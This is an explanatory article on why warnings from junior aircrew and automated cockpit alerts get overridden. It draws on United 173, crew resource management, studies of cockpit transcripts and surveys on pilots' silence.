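# When warnings from junior crew members and automated monitors are overridden

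## Crews, control rooms and the path of a warning

In a cockpit or control room, several people and machines monitor for danger, and one person decides how to respond. That person overrides a warning by choosing not to act on it after receiving it. The warning may come from a junior crew member or from an automated monitor, which is a system that checks data and issues an alert when it detects a possible danger. Investigators have found that ignored warnings of both kinds contributed to airline accidents, and since the late 1970s airlines and regulators have treated this as a problem that training can address.

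Overriding a warning can be correct, because people misread instruments, sensors fail, and many alerts have no danger behind them. A captain who obeyed every warning would eventually shut down a healthy engine. The overrides that need explaining are those where the danger was real and the warning came in time. Nobody has a firm count of these. Eugen Tarnow, who compared cockpit errors with Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority, argued that better monitoring and challenging of captains by first officers might prevent up to 20 percent of all airplane accidents. That figure is an upper estimate from his argument, not a measurement.

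### Who sits where

A modern airliner has two pilots, a captain and a first officer (or co-pilot). Many older jets also carried a flight engineer, who managed the fuel and other systems from a seat behind the pilots until automation took over the job. *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) explains that international rules give the captain final responsibility for the safety of the flight. Either pilot can fly the aircraft while the other monitors. The pilot flying operates the controls, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the flight path, the aircraft's systems and the pilot flying, and speaks up when something is wrong. The two usually swap these roles from one flight to the next to stay in practice, so the first officer flies and the captain monitors on about half of all flights.

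Because the captain and first officer swap the jobs of flying and monitoring, corrections go down the hierarchy when the captain monitors and up when the first officer does. Becker and Ayton looked at 841 accidents and incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2020 for which they could establish who was flying. The captain was flying in 597 of them, or 71 percent, and in almost 80 percent of the cases that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond repair. If the jobs alternate evenly, the captain's share should be near half. To check whether captains simply fly more often, Becker and Ayton also examined 30 collisions with birds and other wildlife, which have little to do with who is flying. The first officer was flying in 16 of them.

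Thirty cases provide only a limited check, and some airlines and authorities require the captain to fly in very poor visibility or into certain difficult airports. Still, these limitations seem unlikely to account for the whole 71 to 29 split. The results fit two explanations that earlier researchers had proposed: a captain who is busy flying has less attention left for the wider situation, and a first officer may hesitate to correct a superior.

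Crews vary between control rooms, but typically operators watch the displays and work the controls, analysts, if there are any, interpret the data, and a shift lead runs the room. A supervisor, who may be in another building, often keeps authority over expensive decisions such as stopping a plant or closing a line. The operator who first sees a problem may therefore need to convince the shift lead and then a supervisor who cannot see the screen.

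### Five steps from danger to action

A warning passes through the same five steps whether it starts with a person or with a machine.

1. **Noticing.** A crew member sees that something is wrong. In an automated monitor, a sensor measures some quantity, such as fuel or height above the ground.
2. **Deciding to speak.** The crew member weighs whether to say anything. A machine has no such moment. Its designers settled the matter in advance when they chose a detection threshold, the value at which the alert goes off.
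3. **Wording.** The crew member may hint, ask, state or command. An alert may be a light, a tone or a recorded voice. Some alerts only report a condition; a ground proximity warning, which announces approaching terrain, can order the crew to pull up.
4. **Reception.** The person in charge hears the warning or misses it, and believes it or doesn't.
5. **Action.** The person in charge changes course, or carries on.

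A warning can fail at any of these steps. Strictly speaking, an override happens only at the last one, after someone has received the warning, but the steps are hard to separate afterwards. Silence on a cockpit recording might mean that the first officer missed the problem, or that he noticed it and kept quiet. A captain who replies "okay" and does nothing may have considered the warning and rejected it, or may not have understood that it was a warning.

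### The authority gradient

How easily a human warning gets through these steps depends partly on the authority gradient, the difference in power and status between the person in charge and the rest of the crew. The gradient is steep when juniors find it hard to object.

Writers usually credit the idea, under the longer name "trans-cockpit authority gradient", to the human-factors specialist Elwyn Edwards in 1975. The original source is hard to find. AnttiK (2023), in *Trans-cockpit authority gradient*, asked a pilots' forum for help after finding only citations, some dated 1975 and some 1988. Other papers credit Robert Alkov and colleagues, who applied the idea to US Navy and Marine Corps helicopter accidents in 1992, but that cannot be right, because Alkov's group took the phrase from Edwards and cited him.

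*Authority Gradients*, an article in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, lists role, ability and force of character as sources of the gradient alongside rank, and its accident summaries show that experience can create one too. When an ATR 72 bounced repeatedly on landing at Rome in 2013 and lost its landing gear, the captain had 9,607 hours on that type of aircraft and the first officer had 14. Investigators called the gradient extremely steep. With a domineering captain, the effect reinforces itself, because he takes comments as challenges and answers them sharply, so the crew offer fewer of them.

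An inverted gradient puts a subordinate in effective control. James Albright, a former US Air Force pilot who writes about flight safety, gives the example of Northwest Airlines Flight 1482 in 1990. Its captain was returning to work after about six years away. Northwest had taken over his old airline, and he did not know the airport well. His first officer, still on probation, had exaggerated his record and won the captain's trust. In poor weather, the captain let him take the lead. The aircraft never left the ground, and the accident killed a crew member and several passengers.

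Albright thinks a crew with no gradient at all faces two dangers. When time is short, nobody has the last word, and after months of flying as equals, a crew may come to ignore even a captain's sound decisions. He describes two easygoing pilots who put every decision to a vote. They flew to Africa and found they did not have enough fuel for the next leg, because each had assumed the other had taken care of it. The SKYbrary article takes a similar view, that a shallow gradient helps when the problem is unclear and the crew need ideas, while a steep one may suit a crisis that calls for immediate action.

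This dispute is partly about the word "gradient", which covers both who may speak and who decides. People who recommend a flat gradient generally mean that everyone should feel free to speak, but that the captain should still make the final decision. Albright wants the same, and his ideal gradient is only slightly steeper than flat.

There is less evidence for the effect of authority gradients outside aviation. Psych Safety's *Authority Gradients Between Team Workers in the Rail Environment* summarises a 2021 review by Luva and Naweed, who found that inquiries into major rail accidents repeatedly blame a gradient between network controllers, train crews and track workers. Almost no dedicated research has tested this explanation.

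### United Airlines Flight 173

The accident that did most to make the problem famous involved no shouting or open refusal. On the evening of 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people aboard was approaching Portland, Oregon, with the first officer flying. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the crew then spent about an hour at low altitude dealing with a landing gear malfunction. *Close-Up*, a reprint of the report on the aviation news site AVweb, gives the sequence to the second.

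When the crew lowered the landing gear, they felt a thump and the aircraft yawed to the right. A green light confirmed that the nose gear was down, but none came on for the main gear. At 17:12 the crew told the controllers they had a gear problem and began to circle at 5,000 feet. They had about 13,334 pounds of fuel, enough for about an hour at the roughly 220 pounds a minute they were burning.

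The flight engineer checked the mechanical indicators on the wings, which showed the main gear down and locked. The flight manual allowed a landing at the captain's discretion in that case, and the airline's maintenance staff had nothing to add. At 17:44 the captain agreed with the company that he would land at about 18:05. He said he would not hurry the flight attendants, who had to prepare the passengers for a possible evacuation. Fuel came up repeatedly from then on.

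| Time | Fuel left (pounds) | The remark | The captain's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:48 | 5,000 | The first officer asks him what the fuel shows | Reads out the figure; a moment later remarks that the feed pump lights are starting to blink |
| 17:50 | just under 5,000 | The flight engineer objects that another fifteen minutes will "really run us low on fuel here" | Keeps to the plan and has the company told to expect a landing with 4,000 pounds |
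| 17:56 | 4,000 | The first officer asks the flight engineer how much is left | Sends the flight engineer to see how the cabin is getting on |
| 18:02 | 3,000 | The flight engineer says "We got about three on the fuel and that's it" | Says "Okay" and talks about what to do if the gear folds on touchdown |
| 18:06 | almost none | The first officer says they are going to lose an engine | Asks "Why?" |

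The aircraft could not have had the promised 4,000 pounds of fuel left at 18:05. Investigators calculated that it would burn at least 3,000 pounds between the 5,000-pound reading and that time, leaving at most 2,000. The flight engineer had objected to the captain's figure, but seconds later he entered 3,000 pounds on the landing card.

At 18:01 the aircraft was about five nautical miles from the airport when a controller asked the crew to turn away from it. The first officer accepted, and the captain did not question the turn. The investigators judged that the accident became inevitable at that point. By the time the captain announced that they would land, they were 17 miles away and an engine was failing. At 18:10, when the total fuel gauge showed 1,000 pounds, he asked the flight engineer to reset a circuit breaker to see whether the gear lights would come on. The remaining engines lost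 power, and at about 18:15 the DC-8 crashed in a wooded part of suburban Portland, six miles short of the airport. No usable fuel was left, and there was no fire. The crash killed eight passengers, the flight engineer and a flight attendant, and seriously injured 23 people.

The report gives two accounts of where the warning failed. Its statement of probable cause blames the captain for failing to respond properly to the low fuel state and to his crew's "advisories" about it, which means the warning failed when it reached him. But one of its findings says that neither of the other two conveyed any concern about running out of fuel until it was too late, which means it failed when they worded it, or earlier. The same few remarks count as warnings in one passage but not in the other. The report also allows that the two juniors may not have grasped how serious the situation was. Everyone in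 the cockpit knew how many pounds of fuel were left, but nobody converted that to minutes aloud, and apparently nobody had the specific job of watching the fuel. A later sidebar in AVweb goes further than the report, stating without qualification that the first officer knew the aircraft was low on fuel and failed to say so convincingly.

If the gradient affected the crew, it did so without open conflict. The recorded exchanges contain no rebuke, and the captain answered when the others spoke to him. The investigators wrote that a captain's stature can put "subtle pressure" on a crew to think as he does. United's manual already required crew members to alert the captain at once to any departure from safe practice. In the investigators' reading, the first officer gave no direct opinion until after the first engine had failed, when he urged the captain to land.

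Two automated warnings also played a part. The feed pump lights came on when usable fuel fell to 5,000 pounds. The captain saw them but took them as confirmation of the gauge ("That's about right") and kept circling, his attention on the landing gear, so the automated alert had no more effect than the crew's warnings. The gear indicator, by contrast, was wrong. Corrosion had let the right main gear drop so hard that it disabled the switch behind the cockpit light. The gear was down and locked the whole time, but the missing light falsely indicated that it was not. The investigators believed the flight could have landed safely within 30 to 40 minutes of the malfunction. To do that, the captain would have had to override the gear indication based on the other evidence, as his manual permitted.

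### The origin of crew resource management

The NTSB adopted its report in June 1979. One of its recommendations, reprinted by AVweb, was that the Federal Aviation Administration have airlines teach "flightdeck resource management", with participative management for captains and assertiveness training for everyone else in the cockpit. NASA held a workshop on the same theme for researchers and airlines that year. This led to crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews in communication, leadership and shared decision-making.

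The Portland crash spurred work that had already begun. Becker and Ayton trace CRM to NASA research of the late 1970s, which found failures of leadership, communication and coordination in several jet accidents. They also cite the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Beneigh and Hubbard (2007), in *CRM Vectors 2007*, particularly emphasize the findings of the researcher H. Ruffell Smith. United was among the first airlines to adopt the training. The early courses addressed both ends of the gradient, the unassertive co-pilot and the authoritarian captain. CRM became compulsory for all airline pilots in 1995, but how much it changes crews' behavior is still disputed.

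## What cockpit recordings show about warnings before accidents

The NTSB's report on the Portland crash left it unclear whether the crew had warned the captain too weakly or the captain had disregarded a good enough warning. Learning which failure is more common requires examining many accidents in the same way, as Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) did with transcripts from 172 accidents in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*. They counted instances of safety voice (speaking up about a perceived danger to someone of equal or higher rank) and scored safety listening (how the others responded). Somebody in the crew spoke up in all but two of the accidents.

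### Coding the transcripts

A cockpit voice recorder picks up conversation and other sounds in the cockpit, and investigators sometimes print a transcript in their report. By January 2018 Noort and colleagues had found 372 transcripts in three online databases. They dropped duplicates, transcripts they could not retrieve and those not in English. That left 172 accidents, which happened between 1962 and 2018 and involved airlines from 42 countries. They killed 11,001 people, roughly 15 percent of all deaths in commercial and corporate aviation over the period.

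The unit of analysis was the conversational turn, meaning everything one person says before someone else speaks. Captains, first officers and flight engineers accounted for 14,128 turns, slightly more than half of them from the juniors. Research assistants marked a turn as safety voice if the speaker raised a potentially dangerous situation or showed concern. Reading out a checklist did not count. They did not label the remaining turns as safety silence, which means withholding a concern, because a transcript cannot show whether the speaker had one.

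For each warning, the assistants read the next three turns and scored the response on a four-point scale.

| Score | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Immediate action | United 173: the first officer says they "can't make anything"; the captain tells him to declare a mayday |
| 1 | Spoken agreement | Tower Air 41: the first officer doubts they will get much of a run-up; the captain agrees and says they will do their best |
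| 0 | Ignored | Air Canada 621: the first officer says they are low on the glide path; the captain says only "Yeah" and "Okay" |
| −1 | Disagreement | Surinam 764: the first officer says they look high; the captain answers "Now it's okay" |

On this scale, a captain who disagrees with a warning scores lower than one who ignores it, even though disagreeing shows that the captain heard it. The scale also doesn't account for timing, so the Portland captain gets the top score for a mayday call made as his engines were flaming out, after an hour of circling.

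To check the coding, Noort and colleagues compared coders' judgments on two randomly chosen transcripts totaling 291 turns. Agreement on what counted as safety voice was 0.62 on Gwet's AC1, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers gave no such figure for the listening scores, which require more interpretation.

### What the crews said and how others responded

On average, 14 percent of the crew's turns in a transcript warned of a danger. Among flights with warnings, the share ranged from about 1 percent on Asiana Airlines 214 to 67 percent on PSA 182. The two flights without warnings were Air India 182, which a bomb destroyed, and TAM 3054.

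Responses averaged 0.89, slightly below the score for spoken agreement. The coders found only favorable responses in 82 accidents and repeated poor ones in 33, with up to 33 in one transcript. Many crews therefore crashed even though their members spoke up and listened to each other. Some of their warnings came too late. A US Air Force co-pilot remarked "lot of birds here" and the captain agreed, but the crew had no time to avoid them. Other warnings concerned a problem nobody could fix. The first officer of SAS 751 asked to return to the airport, and the rest of the crew understood the trouble, but the engines had already taken in ice from the wings.

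On Kalitta Flight 808, the flight engineer remarked on the low airspeed twice while the captain searched for a strobe light near the runway. The captain replied, "Where's the strobe?" and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

The finding that nearly every crew spoke up rests on a low threshold. A single remark by anyone, including the captain, was enough, even if it was only a hint. The coders also had summaries of the accidents, which may have made vague remarks look like warnings. Noort and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research in which people raised only about 44 percent of their concerns, but that figure is a share of concerns, while theirs is a share of crews. A crew that raised only one concern in ten would still count as having spoken up. The result does rule out the simplest explanation, that crews crash without anyone mentioning a danger.

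Noort and colleagues also report that juniors received less favorable responses than captains, and that crew members spoke up less in transcripts with poorer listening. They compared accidents before and after 1981, roughly when airlines began to introduce CRM. Listening was better after 1981, but speaking up was less frequent, which they had not expected. (They write in their conclusion that voice improved, which contradicts their results.) They suggest that crews who listen well need fewer repeated warnings. CRM may also have prevented some accidents, which would have kept the crews it helped most out of the data.

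Longer recordings may also explain part of the fall. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety Listening in High-Risk Situations*, note that older recorders typically kept the last 30 minutes of sound, while recorders from the early 2000s onward keep 120. A longer recording can contain more routine talk, which lowers the share of turns that raise a danger even if the crew give as many warnings.

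### Problems with the statistics

The link between listening and speaking up is weak. Differences in listening account for about 4 percent of the variation in how much crews spoke up, and about 4.5 percent among junior crew members. Noort and colleagues calculated both measures over whole transcripts, without accounting for the order of events, so the result cannot show that a rebuff made anyone fall silent.

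Even the direction of the link between listening and speaking up is uncertain. Higher scores on the published scale mean better listening, and the coefficient relating listening to speaking up is −0.20. Taken literally, that means crews who listened better spoke up less, which would also match the trend over time. Noort and colleagues interpret it the other way, which is correct only if they reversed the scale for this test, and they do not mention doing so.

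Other printed figures do not agree with each other. The paper reports F(1,229) = 1.345 and p = .002 for the comparison between juniors and captains. F compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them, and chance alone tends to produce values near 1. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real difference. An F of 1.345 with those degrees of freedom gives a p of about .25, not .002. The paper also reports that seniority explains 26 percent of the variation, but the F value implies less than 1 percent.

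The reported improvement in listening has the same problem. The paper reports F(1,133) = 1.685 with p below .001, but the correct p for that F is about .20, and it gives the same figures for the yearly trend and the before-and-after comparison. These may be misprints. *Cockpit voice recorder transcript data* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) includes the coded transcripts, so others can rerun the tests. Until someone does, it is unsafe to rely on the claims that juniors were listened to less well than captains and that listening improved. The figures for the fall in speaking up are consistent with each other.

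### Power distance and the national-culture debate

Power distance is how far people in a society or organization accept unequal power. Noort and colleagues measured it with Geert Hofstede's national index, giving each crew the score of the country where their airline was registered. In their model, each extra point multiplied the odds that a junior's turn contained a warning by 0.992. An increase of 50 points, the difference between the United States (40) and Romania (90), therefore multiplies the odds by 0.992^50, or about 0.67. A junior who raised a danger in 14 of every 100 turns at the American score would raise one in about 10 of every 100 at the Romanian score.

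Captains' odds of raising a danger, by contrast, rose by about a third over the same 50 points. Higher power distance was thus associated with a shift in warnings from juniors to captains. Both results narrowly pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the paper includes a great many tests.

Power distance did not predict how well others listened to juniors (the correlation was −0.04, indistinguishable from zero). If these results are right, a culture of deference has more effect on whether the junior speaks up than on how the captain responds.

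The changes after 1981 also appeared mainly among airlines from countries with low power distance. Noort and colleagues infer that CRM needs adapting for other countries, but the choice of 1981 as the dividing line could also explain the pattern. Large American carriers introduced CRM around that year, and smaller operators and other countries followed later. Splitting every country's accidents at 1981 would therefore show the clearest change in the United States, a country with low power distance, even if the training worked equally well everywhere.

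Malcolm Gladwell's *The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes*, a chapter of his 2008 bestseller *Outliers*, takes the argument much further, attributing crashes to cultures in which co-pilots defer to captains. His main example is Korean Air, which had a series of accidents before a turnaround. In an interview that Salon (2008) quoted, he said the airline had been struggling with a "cultural legacy" of hierarchy. National Geographic (2013) reported that observers revived the idea when Asiana 214, flown by another Korean airline, crashed in 2013.

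Warnings made up a smaller share of the talk on Asiana 214 than on any other flight on which somebody spoke up. This seems to fit the theory, but it is weak evidence because the recording ran for about two hours, leaving plenty of time for routine talk to lower the share, and because one flight proves little about a nation.

Critics offered other explanations for the record. MPR News' *Why do airplanes crash?* (2008) pointed out that one of the lost Korean Air jets had been shot down, and that crews on international flights have to work in English. In *Foreign Airline Safety versus U.S. Major Airlines*, the pilot Philip Greenspun (2009) blamed inexperience, arguing that first officers at foreign airlines have spent almost no time in command of an aircraft. A novice of any nationality may keep quiet because he is unsure of his own judgment.

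Enomoto and Geisler (2017), in *Culture and Plane Crashes*, tested the theory across 68 countries. They related the number of accidents in each country from 1970 to 2012 to its number of flights, income per person, winter precipitation and Hofstede scores. Countries with higher power distance had more accidents after adjusting for the other factors, but the association was much weaker than for the number of flights. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between countries) in power distance was associated with 0.06 standard deviations more accidents, compared with 0.98 for the number of flights.

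The model predicts a country's total number of accidents rather than its rate per flight, and 50 extra points of power distance add about 25 accidents to that total, however much the country flies. Luxembourg, with five accidents in the whole period, would gain as many as the United States, with 1,335. The accident counts include corporate jets and military transports, but the flight counts cover only air carriers.

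Individual countries often don't fit the pattern. Malaysia has the highest power distance score in the data, 104, but only 0.8 accidents per million flights, while Canada scores 39 and has 13.8. South Korea, the popular theory's main example, has 2.6, below the United States at 4.5. A modest average relation can hold despite such exceptions, but it doesn't reliably predict any particular airline's safety.

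Part of the difficulty is Hofstede's index, which began with a survey of IBM employees in 30 countries. Critics object that one score per country hides differences among its people. Eleven Arab countries in Enomoto and Geisler's data have the same score, 80, because Hofstede produced one for the whole region. Their accident rates range from 2.8 per million flights in Qatar to 135 in Sudan, which the shared score cannot explain.

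The index tracks some attitudes at work. *Safety sans frontières*, a survey of air traffic staff in 17 European countries, found that safety culture scores varied with Hofstede's dimensions. But questionnaire answers are only indirect evidence of what a first officer says on a bad approach. Noort and colleagues could not find out the nationality of individual pilots, many of whom work for foreign airlines. They argue that the resulting errors would hide part of the effect, which may therefore be larger than they measured. That holds if the errors are random, but it does not address the possibility that power distance stands in for something else, such as national wealth or the experience of first officers. Their tests adjust for neither.

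### What accident transcripts leave out

All 172 flights ended in an accident. When a first officer says "go around" and the captain abandons the landing, there is usually no published transcript, so the cases in which warnings worked are missing.

Studying only crashes can make warnings look much less useful than they are, as an invented example shows. Suppose crews face 10,000 dangerous situations. In 9,990 of them somebody speaks up, and 1 percent of these end in a crash. In the other 10 everyone stays silent, and 20 percent end in a crash. That makes about 100 crashes with a warning and 2 without. A researcher who saw only the crashes would find warnings in 98 percent of them and might conclude that speaking up does little good, even though it made a crash twenty times less likely.

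The transcripts therefore cannot show how often warnings prevent accidents, or how often captains ignore them on ordinary flights. Noort and colleagues acknowledge this and say researchers need data from normal flights and close calls, which airlines guard closely. Researchers would have plenty to study. *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management* (Samu and Kiernan, 2025) cites research showing that pilots have to step in on about 20 percent of flights, to manage malfunctions among other things.

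Recordings of close calls are also scarce because the recorder overwrites old sound as the aircraft keeps flying, often before anyone asks for the recording. PRISM's *SafetyWire* (2026) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration sent operators a safety alert in July 2026 about preserving recorder data.

### Near misses and a finer account of listening

Pandolfo and her two co-authors, both of whom had worked on the 2021 study, added near misses. They analyzed 45 incidents: 15 with deaths, 15 with damage to an aircraft but no deaths, and 15 with neither. They also defined good listening as engaging with the warning by acting on it, asking about it, adding information or giving a considered refusal, dropping the earlier assumption that it means agreement.

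Trans-Air Service 671 lost engines in flight over France in 1992. The first officer suggested landing at a military airfield, but the captain refused because he thought the runway was too short. The first officer then asked the controller how long it was. When the captain heard that it was 4,000 meters, he changed his mind, and they landed there safely. His refusal would get the lowest score on the 2021 scale, although it led the first officer to ask about the runway.

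In other cases, a third party intervened after a warning had failed. In 2017, the crew of Air Canada 759 lined up to land on a taxiway where four airliners were waiting. One pilot asked the controller about lights on the runway. The controller replied, correctly, that nobody else was on the runway, but did not realize that the crew was lined up with the taxiway. Then a pilot in one of the waiting aircraft said over the radio, "Where's this guy going? He's on the taxiway!", and the controller ordered the Air Canada crew to abandon the landing.

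United 1448 got lost in thick fog after landing in 1999 and ended up at the edge of an active runway. Its crew reported their position several times. The controller told them to stand by and cleared a cargo aircraft for takeoff, which passed close overhead. She then cleared US Airways 2998, but its crew refused to move until someone located the United aircraft. In both cases the second warning came from people who were not subordinate to the person they contradicted in the way a first officer is to a captain.

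A crew can take a concern seriously and still get the answer wrong. Before Air New Zealand 901 hit Mount Erebus in 1979, the first officer asked where the mountain was. A guide in the cockpit said it was to their left, the flight engineer agreed, and the crew flew on toward it. Warnings can also be wrong. In 2001 a Japanese controller told the wrong one of two converging airliners to descend. The crew followed his instruction even though their collision alarm was signalling them to climb, and the two aircraft narrowly missed each other.

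Pandolfo and colleagues conclude that good listening prevents harm by giving the team a shared and accurate picture of the situation. The cases fit this account but do not test it strictly. The conversations in the near misses came mostly from radio recordings, which capture pilots talking to controllers but not to each other, while those in the crashes came mostly from cockpit recorders. Comparing the two groups therefore also means comparing conversations between different people.

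This work led to a coding scheme called EARS, which *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) tested on new transcripts. EARS has six codes for listening and two for further warnings after a poor response. Three coders applied the final version to 110 transcripts. The last column below gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 again means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

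| Code | Meaning | Times each coder used it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing | Agrees and acts | 1,611; 1,598; 1,596 | 0.63 |
| Questioning | Asks for repetition or detail | 703; 797; 736 | 0.83 |
| Elaborating | Adds information or an interpretation | 1,309; 1,446; 1,231 | 0.59 |
| Declining | Understands, but disagrees or cannot comply | 51; 2; 72 | 0.24 |
| Dismissing | Ignores, silences or brushes off the speaker | 4; 6; 16 | 0.19 |
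| Token listening | Agrees aloud but does not follow through | 14; 4; 6 | 0.21 |
| Escalating | The same speaker repeats the warning, often more directly | 17; 27; 30 | 0.53 |
| Amplifying | A third party repeats the warning | 2; 2; 5 | 0.00 |

Overall agreement between the coders was 0.77, and it was similar for a fourth coder who worked on 50 of the transcripts. This figure mostly reflects the common codes. Declining and dismissing matter most for overrides, because they separate a captain who considers a warning and rejects it from one who rejects it without considering it. The coders rarely used either code and agreed on them only slightly better than chance. The team refined and tested EARS on 150 incidents, 128 of them in American airspace, so it is less certain how well the scheme works elsewhere.

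Coders also sometimes needed to know how an incident ended to classify a response. One pilot, warned about another aircraft, said he had it in sight and then collided with it. EARS classifies this as token listening, but he may have been looking at a different aircraft. If coders use a collision as evidence of bad listening, a study using the code will tend to find that bad listening leads to collisions.

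In the largest analysis so far, the doctoral thesis *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) applied EARS to 412 incidents and found that good listening helped teams recover an accurate picture of the situation after losing it, which in turn made the outcome less severe. Because these incidents differ in severity, they are much better suited to comparing better and worse outcomes than a collection of accidents alone. Cause and effect are still hard to separate. An engine failure just after takeoff, for example, leaves a crew little time to discuss a warning and little chance of escape, so poor listening and a bad outcome can occur together without the first causing the second.

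## Why junior crew members stay silent or only hint

Transcripts don't include concerns that crew members never voiced, so researchers ask crews about them or set up situations in which the researchers already know what a crew member has seen. Both methods show that junior crew members withhold many concerns. When they do speak, they often use mitigated speech, phrasing a warning as a hint or a question instead of a command.

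### The choice to speak

A first officer who suspects a problem has to weigh the harm a warning could avert against the chance that he is mistaken and the social cost of speaking. As a formula, speaking is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *r* is the probability that a warning would avert the harm if the danger is real, and *H* is the size of the harm. *C* is the expected downside of speaking up, which includes embarrassment, a strained working relationship and the trouble of acting on a false alarm.

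Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first officer thinks an untidy approach has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a crash, and that speaking up would have an even chance of preventing it. Speaking up is then worthwhile if a crash is more than 20,000 times as bad as an awkward moment with the captain, which it surely is, since the first officer is on board too. By the same reasoning, almost any concern about a lethal danger is worth raising, so first officers who keep quiet are probably not weighing the risks this way. They may treat a small probability as zero, or assume that the captain won't listen.

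Experience encourages junior crew members to treat the danger as zero. Airlines expect pilots to break off a landing and go around if the approach is unstabilized, meaning that the speed, altitude or flight path is well off target. Eve Fabre, who studies pilots' decisions, writes in The Conversation that about 3.5 percent of approaches are unstabilized, and that in one study pilots continued to land in 95 percent of the cases where they should have gone around. Landing accidents are rare, so a first officer who calls for a go-around will nearly always interrupt a landing that would have ended safely, and nobody can tell afterward whether the warning was necessary. Going around also has risks, with a hazardous outcome in about one case in ten.

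An airline can reduce the social risk of speaking up by making it part of the first officer's job. Besco (1990), in *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots*, warned that fear of reprisal would silence junior crew members unless senior management backed them. Besco, a psychologist and retired American Airlines captain, quoted a paragraph that had been in his airline's manual for more than 25 years. It made the first officer responsible for always advising the captain of danger, however often the captain ignored him. The captain could reject the advice but could not order him to stop giving it. Copilots at one major airline had a mock code of ethics that advised, "Speak very, very softly when you speak to your Captain," which suggests how much reluctance such a rule had to overcome.

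### What crews report

Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at a European airline about occasions when they could have spoken up about safety. Crew members said they had kept quiet on about half of those occasions, even though the airline, according to HuffPost, had a good safety record and gave its crews more safety training than was usual in the industry.

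*Speaking Up?* (2017), a blog's collection of readings, reproduces the results by job. On a scale from 0 (never spoke up) to 100 (always did), captains averaged 87, flight attendants 58, first officers 31, and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, 28. The crew members also recalled one occasion when they had stayed silent and gave their reasons, often more than one.

| Reason for silence (percent of each group) | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
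|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of damaging relationships | 53 | 43 | 15 | 42 |
| Feeling that it would be futile | 0 | 33 | 23 | 51 |
| Fear of a negative label | 3 | 29 | 21 | 6 |
| Fear of punishment | 0 | 23 | 67 | 81 |
| Conflict between efficiency and safety | 21 | 14 | 70 | 29 |
| Lack of experience | 14 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Status differences | 0 | 11 | 20 | 40 |

First officers who stayed silent mostly worried about getting along with the captain, whom they would sit beside for the rest of the flight. A third thought speaking up would achieve nothing, and few named status itself. Only 13 percent cited lack of experience, which is some evidence against Greenspun's suggestion that inexperience, more than culture, explains quiet first officers. However, people may not like to give inexperience as a reason, and these first officers all worked for a single airline with well-trained crews.

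Captains also stayed silent at times, and about half of those who described such an occasion said they had feared damaging a relationship. Nobody on the aircraft outranks a captain, so part of this silence is ordinary reluctance to criticize a colleague. Flight attendants spoke up about twice as often as the pursers above them, so silence does not simply increase down the hierarchy. All these figures depend on memory, and people may forget concerns that had no consequences.

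Cabin crew must also decide whether a problem is worth interrupting the pilots for. A paper co-written by the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener found that flight attendants held back because they doubted their own information, feared a rebuke, or misunderstood the "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts non-essential talk and interruptions at critical stages of a flight. In 1989 the pilots of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the wrong engine near Kegworth in England. Cabin crew and passengers could see flames from the other engine, but nobody told the pilots, and 47 people died. HuffPost quotes the investigators' finding that the accident could have been prevented if one of those crew members had taken some initiative.

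More recent research suggests that the problem remains. Perkins and colleagues (2022), in *The Persistence of Safety Silence*, surveyed 822 airline pilots, two-thirds of whom said they had hesitated to raise a safety concern between one and ten times a year when flying as first officer. This is compatible with the much higher rate of silence in the European survey, because that survey measured silence as a share of the occasions for speaking. A pilot with only a few serious concerns a year could hesitate over most of them and still report fewer than ten hesitations.

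Researchers in Turkey interviewed 19 first officers and identified 14 themes related to silence, including the captain's manner, reliance on the captain's experience, poor knowledge of the rules and distrust of the reporting system. They linked the silence to Turkey's high power distance. But the first officers also described fear of damaging relationships, fear of a negative label and a sense of futility, which were the three most common reasons among first officers at the European airline. Because the interviews had no comparison group, they cannot show how much national culture adds to the silence.

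### When the captain stops responding

*Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* (2018) describes a 1970s simulator study in which captains faked a blackout while landing. Almost a quarter of the first officers did not take control of the aircraft.

A first officer may stay silent out of deference, but may also fail to notice that something is wrong with the captain. A captain who sits still and says nothing on final approach can appear to be concentrating. Besco stresses that a gradual decline is much harder to detect than a collapse. He credits doctors and a captain at United Airlines with the pioneering work on this problem. He recommends that crews agree in detail beforehand how they will fly each approach, so that the first officer can compare the captain's flying with the plan.

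Training appears to help a great deal. According to the *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine*, training crews to cope with a pilot's physical incapacitation can virtually eliminate the risk from it in aircraft with more than one pilot. The manual's main evidence is a British airline's study, reported in 1984, of more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations simulated during routine checks. A first officer trained this way knows the signs of incapacitation and that he is entitled to act.

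Taking control from a captain who is conscious and wrong is harder than taking over from one who is unconscious. Besco pointed out in 1990 that everyone understood a captain who said "I've got it", while copilots had no equivalent phrase. In the doctoral thesis *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making* (2024), Becker found that status still discourages intervention, but also that pilots in general are reluctant to take over the controls. Some of the hesitation would therefore remain even between pilots of equal status.

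### Rank as a sign of competence

Rank can also affect how confident a junior is that he is right. In *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998) gave student aviators biographies of two colleagues that were identical except that one was a pilot and the other a copilot. The students rated the pilot higher on competence, intelligence, leadership and verbal ability, and even on teaching ability, which has little to do with flying.

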